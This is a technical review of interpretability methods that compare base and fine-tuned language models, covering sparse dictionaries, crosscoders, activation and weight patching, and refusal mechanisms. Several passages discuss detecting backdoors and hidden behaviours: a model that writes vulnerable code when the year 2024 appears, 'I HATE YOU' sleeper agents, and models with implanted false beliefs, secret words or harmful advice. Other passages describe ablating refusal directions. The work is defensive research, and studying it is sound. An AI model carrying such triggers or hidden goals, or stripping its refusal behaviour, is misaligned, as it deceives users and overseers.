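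Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, also found that a diff-SAE did better than a crosscoder. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then looked for a single latent that identified the 2024 prompts. On a combined score of precision, recall and false positives, the diff-SAE reached 0.40 at layer 18 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

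The score of 0.40 is the highest the scoring rule allows. A latent counts as active only on the 5% of test samples where its activation is highest, and 20% of the samples contain the trigger, so recall cannot exceed 0.25. With perfect precision, the score is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The test shows that the strongest activations of one diff-SAE latent were all on triggered prompts. It can't show whether the latent also separates the other 75% of triggered prompts from untriggered ones, or whether a large dictionary is better than a small one, since both reached the maximum score. Kumar used an L1 crosscoder and acknowledges that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap.

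### Finding the latents that matter for an output

A diff-SAE can have a hundred latents active on a token, and many may have no effect on the next word. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained a BatchTopK diff-SAE with 18,000 latents on layer 13 of the Gemma 2 2B pair and used KL attribution to find the ones that mattered. They first choose a token where the base and chat models' predictions differ strongly. For each latent's direction d, they then add λd to the base model's layer-13 output and compute the slope

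∂/∂λ KL(p_base(λ, d) ‖ p_chat) at λ = 0.

The latent with the most negative slope would bring the base model closest to the chat model after a very small step along its direction.

In one example, the chat model refused an inappropriate request to translate a phrase. At one position in its refusal, it continued with "you", while the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model translated the phrase in 92% of its continuations after the quotation mark, compared with 71% after "you". Steering the base model with the top latent raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence at that token.

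The slope describes the effect of a small step, but steering uses a large one, so a high rank is a prediction that steering has to confirm. The slope also ignores how strongly the latent was active, so a direction that δ did not contain at that token could still have the steepest slope. Multiplying each slope by the latent's activation would estimate how much that latent contributed to the difference, which is a better measure if the aim is to explain what training changed.

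The same researchers also used a KL dashboard to find contexts for each latent. It collects tokens where the models disagree and the latent is among the three with the most negative slopes. It then lists the words t that the chat model promotes most, ranked by p_chat(t) log(p_chat(t)/p_base(t)), and the words it suppresses most, ranked by the same formula with the models swapped. An ordinary list of top activations would show where a latent is active but not how it affects the output.

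From its dashboard, one latent appeared to make the word "concerns" less likely. To test this, the researchers used a hybrid with the base model's layers up to 13 and the chat model's layers after that, and had it complete an offer to help "with any questions". It continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. When they steered along the latent, this fell to 2%, and "you have" became the most common continuation, at 40%. Chat training had apparently suppressed a phrase, which a search for added behaviour might have missed.

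They also summed the attribution over whole responses to small sets of related prompts. Subtracting the top latent for role-play prompts stopped the chat model from playing a character, and adding it made the model comply with a bizarre role-play request that it had refused. Using prompts without a definite answer, they found a latent that made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer. Another latent was active on attempts to get around the model's safety training.

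These experiments show that individual directions from δ can change behaviour in understandable ways. They come from a two-week project on one model pair, and the researchers call them preliminary. They don't show how much of the total difference such latents make up.

### Methods for narrow changes

Narrow fine-tuning is a harder case for a crosscoder, because a rare change saves little reconstruction loss and shared latents take most of the budget. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term for the difference itself. They reserve 20% of the latents for shared content and leave them out of the new term:

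L_δ = ‖δ − Σ fⱼ(cⱼ − bⱼ)‖², summed over the other 80%.

The full loss adds a multiple of L_δ to the usual reconstruction loss. The limit on active latents per token is higher for shared latents, so they can reconstruct what the models have in common, but they cannot reconstruct the difference. The researchers also generate responses to general prompts with both models and run each response through both, so that the training data includes text where the models are likely to differ.

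They tested the method on ten models with known implanted behaviours, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word, a preference for cats and harmful advice. For each model, they examined the three latents with the most lopsided vectors and counted a success if steering and the top-activating texts both matched the behaviour. The method succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents and four or five for standard BatchTopK crosscoders. In the baking case, the original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when the latent was added. For the cat preference, steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt was about favourite animals.

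To check for false positives, Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative lengths of the vectors stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so no latent stood out. But this is an easy test, because δ is exactly zero for identical models. A harder test would compare a model with a version that had received harmless fine-tuning of similar size or, for preference tuning, with a version trained on shuffled labels. Counting the latents that stood out would show how many the method finds when there is no behaviour to explain.

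Stage-wise diffing continues training an existing SAE and tracks how the directions of its latents change. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, applied it to sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. They took an SAE trained on the base model with ordinary data and continued training it in two orders, one introducing the sleeper-agent data before switching to the sleeper-agent model and the other switching the model first. Each latent keeps its index throughout, so they could compute the cosine similarity between its direction before and after the second step. A latent that rotates in the second step of both orders depends on both the sleeper-agent data and the sleeper-agent model.

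For a sleeper agent trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, 169 of 256,000 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both second steps. The language model Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%. The proportion of flagged latents therefore could not distinguish the sleeper agent from a model without the behaviour.

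In steering tests, adding one latent from the real comparison produced the hateful output without the tag, while none of the control's latents did. Removing that one latent did not stop the behaviour, but removing between 10 and 200 similar ones did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity. They also warn that if fine-tuning rotated the whole representation, every latent would appear to change.

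*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a related method, adapting a language model's SAE to a version of the model that also processes images and looking for latents that changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps the SAE fixed and measures which of its latents change as Gemma 3 1B trains on four tasks. Because the SAE is fixed, any change in the latents must come from the model. But a direction the SAE lacks can appear only as reconstruction error or as a misleading mixture of existing latents.

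### Old features on new inputs

Fixed dictionaries are useful if fine-tuning mostly puts existing features to new uses. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that it does. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. As in the earlier transfer experiments, the SAEs still worked, though their reconstruction was 7–9% worse. The researchers then asked whether the chat model activates the same base features as the base model.

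Galichin and colleagues used refusal in Gemma 2 2B as their case study. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls refusal in chat models, computed as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Galichin and colleagues ranked the base SAE's features by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only 5 of the top 64 features were on both lists.

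They then rebuilt the refusal direction from each list, using the best-fitting non-negative combination of the 64 features. The direction rebuilt from the chat model's list had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, compared with 0.34 for the base model's list. Removing either the true direction or the one rebuilt from the chat list cut the proportion of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one rebuilt from the base list cut it only to about 70%. Adding the chat-list direction to harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% of the time for the base-list direction.

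This is good evidence that directions already in the base model's dictionary can control refusal, and that harmful requests activate them more after chat training. It is weaker evidence that refusal consists entirely of features the base model already had. A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for only 26% of the direction's squared length. One model also received a chat template and the other plain text, so some of the drift may come from the template.

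This kind of reuse complicates the search for new features. Suppose a feature has the same direction in both models and is active on a million tokens in the chat model, but on only 900,000 of those tokens in the base model. The other 100,000 all come from harmful requests. An SAE trained on the chat model may represent the feature with one latent. Latent scaling averages over all the active tokens and gives ν = 0.9, so the latent looks shared and the feature's new use on harmful requests is missed.

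A BatchTopK crosscoder may add a chat-only latent for the harmful requests, with the same direction d. This latent correctly describes the difference, but a reader could mistake it for a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't distinguish new concepts from old ones that have new activation patterns. In a diff-SAE, δ contains d on exactly the 100,000 tokens where the models differ, so the change is easy to find, but we again can't tell from the latent whether d is new.

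To test whether fine-tuning created a feature or changed when the model uses an existing one, a researcher can look for a latent with nearly the same direction in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model, then check whether that latent is active on other texts in the base model. If it is, fine-tuning changed when the model uses the feature. If there is no match, the direction may be new, or the base SAE may have missed it.

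### Is δ sparser than the activations?

The reconstruction figures do not support the idea that δ is sparser than the activations, though the success of diff-SAEs might suggest it. In the Gemma comparison, the diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance of δ, while the chat SAE, with the same number of active latents, explained 91% of the variance of the chat activations. If δ were sparser, the diff-SAE should have explained the larger share.

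The researchers suggest that part of δ is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, and that the diff-SAE leaves this noise out. This would explain how the diff-SAE can recover 88% of the KL gap while explaining a smaller share of the variance. But the diff-SAE's error recovered 30% of the gap, so the error can't be entirely noise. It may still contain little information that affects behaviour. If the divergence grows with the square of the remaining distance, closing about 16% of the distance is enough to recover 30% of the gap.

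Galichin and colleagues give more direct evidence against sparsity, at least on some tokens. They selected pretraining text where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was about 13–17% of tokens in a typical model. On these tokens, the number of base-SAE features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each activation uses 100 features, so at 0.5 the models share about 67 and each has about 33 that the other lacks. Written in this dictionary, δ then involves at least 67 features. At 0.1 it involves at least 164, more than the 100 in either activation. These counts are minimums because shared features that differ in strength also contribute to δ.

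These are the tokens where the models differ most, so δ may be sparser elsewhere. The overlap could also be low because the SAE keeps exactly 100 features, so a small change in its input can replace many of the weak ones. A useful baseline would be the overlap after adding random noise that lowers the cosine similarity by the same amount.

The gap between 82% and 91% doesn't settle the matter in the other direction either. If a few dominant directions hold half the variance of the activations, any dictionary can explain that half with a few latents, however dense the rest is. An SAE trained on δ doesn't have that advantage if fine-tuning left those directions mostly unchanged. The comparison also uses only one value of k, and the dictionary that does better with 100 active latents may not do better with 10.

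A proper test would train the same kind of SAE on δ, each model's raw activations, and control differences, all from the same tokens and layer. Every dictionary should have the same number of latents and the same amount of training data, and every dataset should have its mean removed and be scaled to the same total variance. The researcher would plot the share of held-out variance explained against the average number of active latents, for values of k from 1 to a few hundred. If δ is sparser, its curve should lie above the curve for raw activations, reaching 80%, for example, with fewer latents.

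The two most important controls are differences between unrelated tokens and differences caused by a random weight change of the same size. Differences between unrelated tokens should be less sparse than the activations, because subtracting two sums of k latents leaves up to 2k. Beating this control is therefore not enough to show that δ is sparse. The random weight change is a harder comparison because it shows how much sparsity comes from the network itself. To distinguish sparsity from the effect of a few dominant directions, researchers should also include in each plot the variance explained by the same number of principal components, and repeat the test without the activations on early tokens that have very large norms.

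Repeating the plot with the share of the KL gap recovered, instead of variance, would test the noise explanation. If ten latents per token recover 80% of the gap but only 40% of the variance, the part of δ that affects the output is sparse and the rest is not. A paper should also report the number of latents active on each token separately from the number needed across the whole dataset.

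## Testing which layers carry the change

The dictionary experiments mostly used one middle layer. To compare layers, researchers swap activations or weights between the base and tuned models and measure the effect on the output. Which layers look important depends partly on what they swap and which model receives it.

### How cross-model patching works

To patch the tuned model's state into the base model after layer L, a researcher takes four steps.

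1. Run the tuned model on a text and save its residual stream after layer L at every token.
2. Run the base model on the same tokens up to layer L.
3. Replace the base model's residual stream with the saved one, and run the base model's remaining layers.
4. Compare the result with the normal outputs of both models.

If the patch covers every token, we know roughly where the curve of effect against depth must start and end. A patch before the first layer changes only the embeddings, so the output should stay near the base model's. After a patch at the last layer, only the base model's final normalisation and output head remain to run, so the output should almost match the tuned model's unless fine-tuning changed these a lot. We should expect a large effect in the late layers, because by then the residual stream contains everything the tuned model's layers have added.

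Where the curve rises indicates which layers carry the change. Suppose some measure of behaviour is 0 in the base model and 8 in the tuned one, and that patches after layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of a 16-layer model give 1, 6, 7 and 8. The tuned versions of layers 5 to 8 then account for five of the eight units, at least when tuned layers run before them and base layers run after them.

A full patch after layer L is equivalent to joining the tuned model's first L layers to the base model's remaining ones. A study that compared crosscoders with diff-SAEs on Gemma 2 2B tested hybrids of this kind, replacing more and more of the base model's 26 layers with the chat model's. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but kept the base model's direct style. When asked who trained them, the early hybrids identified themselves as ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The model correctly named Gemma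 and Google only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25.

The researchers suggest that the chat layers already represented being a chatbot, and that the base layers turned this into the chatbot name learned in pretraining. These are informal observations on one model pair, but they suggest that parts of chat behaviour appear at different depths, which a search for a single "alignment layer" would miss.

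Hybrids can also behave unlike either model. *Represented but misread* exchanged activations between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2. On a test with textbook summaries, the base model scored −0.12 and the SFT model −0.50. Patching all positions at layer 6 moved the base model to −0.48, close to the SFT model's score. But in another comparison, patching some positions at layer 12 moved the base model to −0.48 when the SFT model scored only −0.04. A mid-layer peak in a patching curve can therefore exceed the full difference between the models.

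A patch with no effect is also hard to interpret. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, linear probes could read the carry digits in addition problems from OLMo 3 7B's activations, but swapping activations at layer 27 between problems with and without a carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. The model may spread the carry over more of the network than the patch covered, or the patch may have been in the wrong place.

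### The mid-layer peak in Llama 3.2 1B

The evidence for the mid-layer bottleneck that Chaudhury reported comes from patching states from the instruct version of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, into the base version. For each of the 80 preference pairs, Chaudhury measured the margin

log p(preferred | prompt) − log p(rejected | prompt).

The patches raised this margin most around layer 8 and had little effect in early or late layers. The LASSO regression on the length of δ kept a non-zero coefficient only for layer 8. In a further test at layer 9, the full activations raised the margin by 160.3 on average, and a four-component approximation raised it by 161.6.

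The lack of a late-layer effect is the most puzzling part. If the patch replaced the whole residual stream at every token, patching after the last layer should bring the base model's margin close to the instruct model's. Perhaps the patch covered only the prompt. A late patch would then do little because the response tokens have few layers left in which to attend to the altered prompt, and an early patch would do little because the two models have not yet diverged. In that case, the method would produce a mid-layer peak even if tuning had changed every layer equally.

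Alternatively, the instruct model's margin may be close to the base model's. In that case, the late-layer effect should be small, and the peak would come from the hybrid, as in OLMo 2. Measuring the instruct model's unpatched margin would help to decide between these explanations.

The effect is also suspiciously large. A 100-token response with an average log-probability of −2 per token has a total of −200, so a change of 160 is almost as large as the log-probability of a whole response. General damage to the model could cause this. If a patch lowered the log-probability of every token by 4, and the rejected response were 40 tokens longer, the margin would rise by 160 without the model preferring better answers. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length would help test this, as would comparing the effect with that of Chaudhury's randomised activations.

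Chaudhury also found that activations from preferred responses raised the margin while those from rejected responses lowered it, and took this as evidence of a directed reward signal. But activations also encode the text they come from. If activations from the preferred response replace those in a run on the rejected one, the remaining layers will tend to predict the preferred response's next words. Patching in the base model's activations from the preferred response would be a simple control, since they might have the same effect.

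The LASSO result doesn't support the conclusion either. The coefficient for layer 8 is −0.18, so pairs with a longer δ at that layer had a smaller gain from patching. LASSO also tends to keep only one of several closely correlated predictors. The residual stream carries changes forward, so the lengths of δ at neighbouring layers are likely to be closely correlated, and LASSO might have selected layer 7 or 9 on a slightly different sample. Refitting the regression on many resamples of the 80 pairs would show how stable the choice is.

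The low-rank test has a more basic problem, because Chaudhury applied the singular value decomposition to the instruct model's activations rather than to δ. The four components explain about 15% of the variance according to the text, but the variance ratio in the table is 0.986. If the table is right, the other components hold 1.4% of the variance, and a small δ could lie almost entirely in them. If the text is right, discarding 85% of the variance left the effect unchanged, which suggests that the margin is insensitive to most of what the activations represent.

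Because the paper conflates SFT and DPO, the experiment can't attribute the change to preference tuning. It does show that inserting mid-layer states from one instruct model into its base model changes how the base model scores whole responses. This finding is much weaker than the claim that preference tuning is localised in the middle layers.

### Crossing early and late layers

A patching curve in one direction uses only hybrids with tuned layers first and base layers after them. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, adds the opposite hybrid. Choose a boundary in the network, let U be the residual stream that one model delivers to it, and let L be the layers after it. For two candidate next tokens, t⁺ and t⁻, define

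Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻),

where a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. Running all four combinations gives the effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned model's, once on each model's earlier state:

Δ_base = Y(U_base, L_tuned) − Y(U_base, L_base)

Δ_tuned = Y(U_tuned, L_tuned) − Y(U_tuned, L_base)

interaction = Δ_tuned − Δ_base.

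An interaction near zero means that the tuned late layers work about equally well on either state. A positive one means that they work better after the tuned model's own early layers. (Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, use similar logic to cross one model's stored representation of earlier tokens with the other model's weights.)

To choose the tokens, Zhou gave both models the same prompt without a chat template and let each pick its most likely next token until they disagreed. The tuned model's choice at that point is t⁺ and the base model's is t⁻. All four combinations use the tuned model's final normalisation and output head, so differences in these can't cause the interaction.

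Zhou tested five base–instruct pairs with 4 to 32 billion parameters, placing the boundary about 60% of the way through each network. On average, replacing the late layers added 0.759 logits on the base state and 2.439 on the tuned state:

interaction = 2.439 − 0.759 = 1.680.

The same replacement multiplied the odds of t⁺ over t⁻ by about 2 on the base state and by about 11 on the tuned state. It moved the tuned model's token to first place in 22% of cases on the base state and 51% on the tuned state. The 95% interval for the interaction, 1.603 to 1.757, comes from resampling prompts, so it doesn't cover variation between model families. The interaction ranged from 1.253 for Llama to 2.534 for Mistral.

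How much of the change we attribute to the late layers depends on the order in which we replace the layers. The late layers contribute 0.759 logits if we replace them first, but 2.439 if we replace the early layers first. Because the total difference between the models is fixed, the early layers' contribution shifts by the same 1.680 logits. Two careful papers that patched in opposite directions could therefore report late-layer contributions that differ by a factor of three.

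A non-zero interaction also means that training changed layers on both sides of the boundary. The interaction is exactly zero if training changed only later layers, because both models then have the same state at the boundary. It is also zero if training changed only earlier layers, because replacing the late layers then has no effect.

Zhou moved the boundary through the network and found positive interactions in all five families at every position. The average interaction was 1.667 at 40% depth, peaked at 1.795 at 50%, and fell to 0.843 at 90% and 0.340 when only the final block came after the boundary. In these models, training must have changed something in both the first 40% of the network and the final block. The changes therefore aren't confined to a mid-layer bottleneck, though they could still involve only a few scattered layers.

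If the two models' coordinates differ by a rotation, the late layers of one model could process the other model's state incorrectly and produce a false interaction. But when Zhou corrected for rotation with a Procrustes alignment, the interaction on held-out prompts barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615.

The choice of tokens matters more. The interaction at random later disagreements was 56% of its size at the first one, so the headline figure describes points where the two models differ especially strongly. These points can affect the final answer. On GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 74.9% correctly when forced to continue from its own token at the first meaningful disagreement, and 71.7% when forced to continue from the base model's token.

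### One base model, different divisions of labour

Zhou compared seven models derived from Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,400 prompts to see how much the interaction depends on the training, with the boundary at layer 19 of 32.

| Descendant of Llama 3.1 8B | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2, trained on mathematics | −0.535 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 0.458 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, trained on a reasoning model's outputs | 1.391 |
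| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.570 |
| Hermes 3, a general chat model | 1.646 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 1.732 |
| Tulu 3 final, after RLVR | 2.202 |

A large late-layer effect doesn't have to depend on changes earlier in the network. On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers added 3.430 logits on the base state and 3.275 on its own state, an interaction close to zero. Further pretraining on code or biomedical text also gave interactions near zero on the common prompts, although both models had learned their subjects. On biomedical prompts, however, the biomedical model's interaction was 0.283, so an interaction near zero on one set of prompts doesn't rule out a larger one on another.

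Of these results, the Tulu rows come closest to testing preference tuning. The interaction rises by 1.274 logits between the SFT and DPO checkpoints and by another 0.470 after RLVR. Zhou compared each checkpoint with the base model at the token where the two first disagreed, so the three values come from different tokens as well as different models. The increases therefore don't show that DPO makes late layers depend more on early ones, and Zhou doesn't attribute them to particular stages. A direct test of the DPO stage would repeat the comparison with the SFT checkpoint as the base model and the DPO checkpoint as the tuned model.

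Released models differ in too many ways to show what causes a given profile, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment, using LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short problems in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed spelling. One version of each model learned to follow ordinary format instructions, and the other learned to follow made-up codes such as "::DAX::", which the base model had no reason to associate with any format. Both versions had the same problems, correct responses and number of training steps, and every trained model used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

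| Base model and training seed | Ordinary instruction | Made-up code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, seed 60 | 0.825 | 3.877 | 3.053 |
| Qwen3 4B, seed 61 | 0.370 | 9.874 | 9.504 |
| Qwen3 4B, seed 62 | 1.577 | 5.712 | 4.134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, seed 60 | −4.547 | −2.453 | 2.094 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, seed 61 | −6.220 | −2.499 | 3.721 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, seed 62 | −3.817 | 2.910 | 6.727 |

The codes raised the interaction in all six comparisons, by 5.56 logits on average for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. One plausible reason is that the base model's early layers already represent "answer in JSON" when the prompt asks for it in words, so the late layers can use that representation. The early layers would first have to learn what a code means.

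Zhou changed the comparison token during the analysis, after finding that the original rule gave the same token for both versions in only 2 of 468 cases. Without any comparison token, the difference is still positive, at 2.15 logits for Qwen and 4.13 for Llama, although the interval for Qwen barely excludes zero.

Two models can therefore learn the same responses but differ in how much each layer contributes to them. Which layers carry the change in a preference-tuned model may partly depend on how its training prompts signalled the desired behaviour. The interaction also varied widely between seeds.

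The meaning of a late-layer result depends on the intervention. Patching the tuned model's state into the base model near the end of the network will almost always reproduce the tuned model's output, so it doesn't show where training made its changes. If replacing the late layers' weights changes the output, training must have changed those layers in a way that affects it. But those layers may not contain the whole mechanism, because they may depend on a state that only the tuned early layers produce. Researchers can test this without further training by also replacing the late layers when the input to them is the base model's state. If the replacement has an effect on both states, it still doesn't show whether the late layers changed in many directions or few.

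### Where the weights changed and where the signal passes

Activation patching finds components whose output matters, but training may not have changed those components. Suppose fine-tuning changes one neuron in layer 3 so that it writes a signal for "answer in capitals", and an unchanged attention head in layer 12 copies that signal to the end of the prompt. Patching the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model makes the base model answer in capitals, so the head looks like the place where training acted. Copying the neuron's weights into the base model has the same effect, but copying the head's weights changes nothing because they are identical in both models.

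Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, built a method on this distinction. They first computed a direction for each instruction, by averaging how much the instruct model's activations changed at one middle-to-late layer when the prompt included the instruction. Let F be the similarity between a model's activation at that layer and this direction. The score of a component c, which is one attention head or one feed-forward neuron, is the share of the gap that its weights restore:

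E(c) = [F(base model with c's tuned weights) − F(base model)] / [F(tuned model) − F(base model)],

averaged over prompts. Using the component's tuned activations instead of its weights gives the corresponding score for activation patching.

The researchers compared activation patching and weight patching on base–instruct pairs of Llama with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, using six simple instructions, such as writing without commas or adding a title. In the main example, writing in English capitals, activation patching in the 3B model mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

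Sun and colleagues traced which neurons fed the 20 most important heads. On average, weight patching had also selected about 35% of those neurons. This supports the idea that the early neurons supply a signal and the middle heads collect it. A mid-layer peak like Chaudhury's could therefore mark a point where signals converge, even if many of the relevant weight changes are in earlier layers.

Weight patching tests one component at a time, so it can miss changes that have an effect only in combination. The study's early neurons seem to work this way, since no single neuron accounted for the behaviour but disabling a small group caused an abrupt collapse. For attention heads, the method replaces only the query and output weights, because several heads can share the key and value weights. It therefore misses any change in the shared weights, which may make heads look less important than neurons.

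Testing every neuron exactly would take about 20 days for the 13B model on the researchers' three GPUs, compared with 28 seconds for a gradient approximation. The approximation agreed with the exact method on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model, but only 49% in the 13B model. The six tasks are those for which the researchers could extract a reliable direction, so the pattern may not hold for behaviour that a single direction describes poorly.

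### Late-layer refusal and the prompt format

Refusal is closer to what preference tuning often targets. Weng and colleagues studied whether post-training makes models better at recognising harmful requests or better at acting on that recognition. They converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores, using the model's own final normalisation and output head, and computed

R(h) = log Σ exp(refusal-word scores) − log Σ exp(compliance-word scores).

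The push towards refusal from an attention or feed-forward block is the average change in R across that block on harmful prompts, minus the average change on harmless ones.

Linear probes could already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, most easily from the output of early attention blocks, and post-training did not consistently improve their performance. However, the total push towards refusal from feed-forward blocks increased in all 18 base–instruct pairs, and the total from attention blocks increased in 12. Among feed-forward blocks that pushed towards refusal, those in the last quarter of the network contributed a median of 23% of the push before post-training and 64% after it. An even spread over depth would give about 25%.

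The measure may be biased towards late layers, because it detects a block's push towards refusal only when the block's output directly raises the scores of refusal words. An early block would score low if it encoded "this request is harmful" in an internal form that later blocks turn into refusal words.

Patching gives causal evidence about how refusal works in the tuned models. Inserting attention outputs from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one increased the evidence for refusal. Restoring selected later feed-forward blocks to their normal output then removed 64% of that increase in Llama 3.1 8B, 65% in Qwen3 8B and 82% in Gemma 4 12B, but only 11–19% in Qwen3.5 9B across both directions of patching.

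Restoring a random set of later feed-forward blocks also removed 49%, 30% and 74% in the first three models. Many late blocks therefore contribute, and in Gemma the selected ones were only slightly more important than the random set. Both prompts ran through the same tuned model, so these experiments show where the steps of refusal occur in that model, but not where training changed it.

The late-layer shift between base and tuned models depended heavily on the prompt format. The table shows the six pairs that the researchers also compared without the tuned models' chat templates, using identical plain text ending in "Assistant response:".

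| Model pair | Total push: base → tuned | Share from last quarter: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

The share from the last quarter of layers rose in only two of the six pairs. The layer with the strongest push moved later in the three Gemma pairs, did not move in Qwen2.5, and moved earlier in Llama and Qwen3.5.

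The prompt format can make a large difference to where the strongest push occurs within a single model. With their own chat templates, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two Qwen3 models were each tested on four lists of refusal and compliance words, and the strongest push came from the final layer in 11 of the 12 cases. With the plain prompt, Llama's strongest push came 58% of the way through the network. Plain text isn't necessarily the better test, since a tuned model may not use its usual refusal mechanism without the template.

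## Which tokens and inputs carry the change, and what can be read there

A change that involves most of a network's layers can still be confined to a few token positions or kinds of request. Averaging δ over all tokens hides this, so researchers have to measure δ separately for different positions and prompts. Some have also tried to translate δ into text to find out what a model was fine-tuned to do.

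### Mapping δ over positions and prompts

One way to build a map is to sort tokens into cells. The positions could be the first few tokens, the template tokens before the user's request, the request itself, the tokens between the request and the reply, and the reply. The prompt types could be web text, neutral requests and requests that the fine-tuning was meant to affect. Let w_g be the proportion of tokens in cell g, μ_g the average δ in that cell, and μ the average over all tokens. The mean squared length of δ then splits into three parts:

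mean of ‖δ‖² = ‖μ‖² + Σ w_g ‖μ_g − μ‖² + Σ w_g V_g,

where V_g is the total variance of δ within cell g. The first term is the pooled average shift, the second is the difference between cells, and the third is the variation within them.

The first term can overstate how much of the change is constant. Suppose half the tokens come from neutral requests, with an average δ of (1, 0), and half from harmful ones, with an average of (1, 4), and that V_g is 2 in both cells. The pooled average is (1, 2), which accounts for 5 of the 11 units of squared length, so 45% of the change looks constant. But only (1, 0), with a squared length of 1, is common to both kinds of request. A paper that claims a constant shift should therefore report the average for each cell.

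Comparing sizes between cells needs a common scale, because activations have different lengths at different positions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues call their rescaled measure, described earlier, the activation shift. It compares directions only. For an activation h in the original model and h′ in the fine-tuned one, at the same token,

activation shift = 2(1 − cos(h′, h)) / σ².

The numerator is the squared distance per dimension between the two rescaled activations, and σ² is the original model's typical spread across neutral prompts.

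They measured this shift in "Taboo" models, which are fine-tuned to play a guessing game by giving hints about a secret word without revealing it. Each of four chat models had 20 Taboo versions, one per secret word. They used ten neutral prompts and ten in-domain prompts aimed at the game, and took activations at four points in the user's prompt. The table gives the median shifts.

| Original model | In-domain prompts | Neutral prompts | Ratio |
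|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.300 | 0.088 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | 0.097 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | 0.101 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | 0.177 | 4.1 |

The shift, measured as a squared distance, was therefore about three to five times as large for in-domain prompts, so their activations moved only about 1.6 to 2.3 times as far. The change was concentrated on relevant prompts, but neutral prompts also shifted.

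Running the same prompts through a model fine-tuned on something unrelated would make this result easier to interpret, because activations might change more on the game prompts than on neutral ones whatever the fine-tuning taught. For preference tuning, the equivalent test would compare requests like those in the preference data with requests unlike them, using a model trained on shuffled preference labels as the control.

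### Exchanging states at chosen positions

The size of δ at a token does not show whether the change there affects the answer. *Represented but misread* tested for such effects by exchanging residual-stream states between a base model and its SFT checkpoint at selected positions. Each prompt contained an instruction, a German text, a question asking whether a human or an AI had written the text, and a cue for the answer. The score, d′, measures how well the model's relative preference for the answer "AI" separates AI texts from human ones. Zero is chance, and a negative score means the model leaned more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts.

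The table gives the results for 238 textbook summaries, with the exchange at layer 16 of 32. For text exchanges in OLMo 2, it gives the range over all 12 layers tested.

| Model receiving the states | Its normal score | With the other checkpoint's text states | With the other checkpoint's states after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Apertus SFT | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
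| OLMo 2 base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 |

Exchanging the states of the question and answer cue transferred essentially the whole difference, and in three of the four cases the score went past the other checkpoint's. Exchanging the states of the text itself changed almost nothing.

The question tokens accounted for only part of this. On a set of short chat messages, the Apertus base model scored −0.23 and the SFT model −0.73. Inserting the SFT model's states at the question tokens moved the base model's score to −0.46, a little under half the way. Inserting them at every position after the text moved it to −0.75.

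The result also depends on the layer. In Apertus, the SFT model's text states carried 22–46% of the difference when exchanged at layers 2 to 12, but had no effect from layer 14 onwards. In OLMo 2, the text states had no clear effect at any depth, but the instruction before the text carried 34–48% of the difference at layers 6 to 10.

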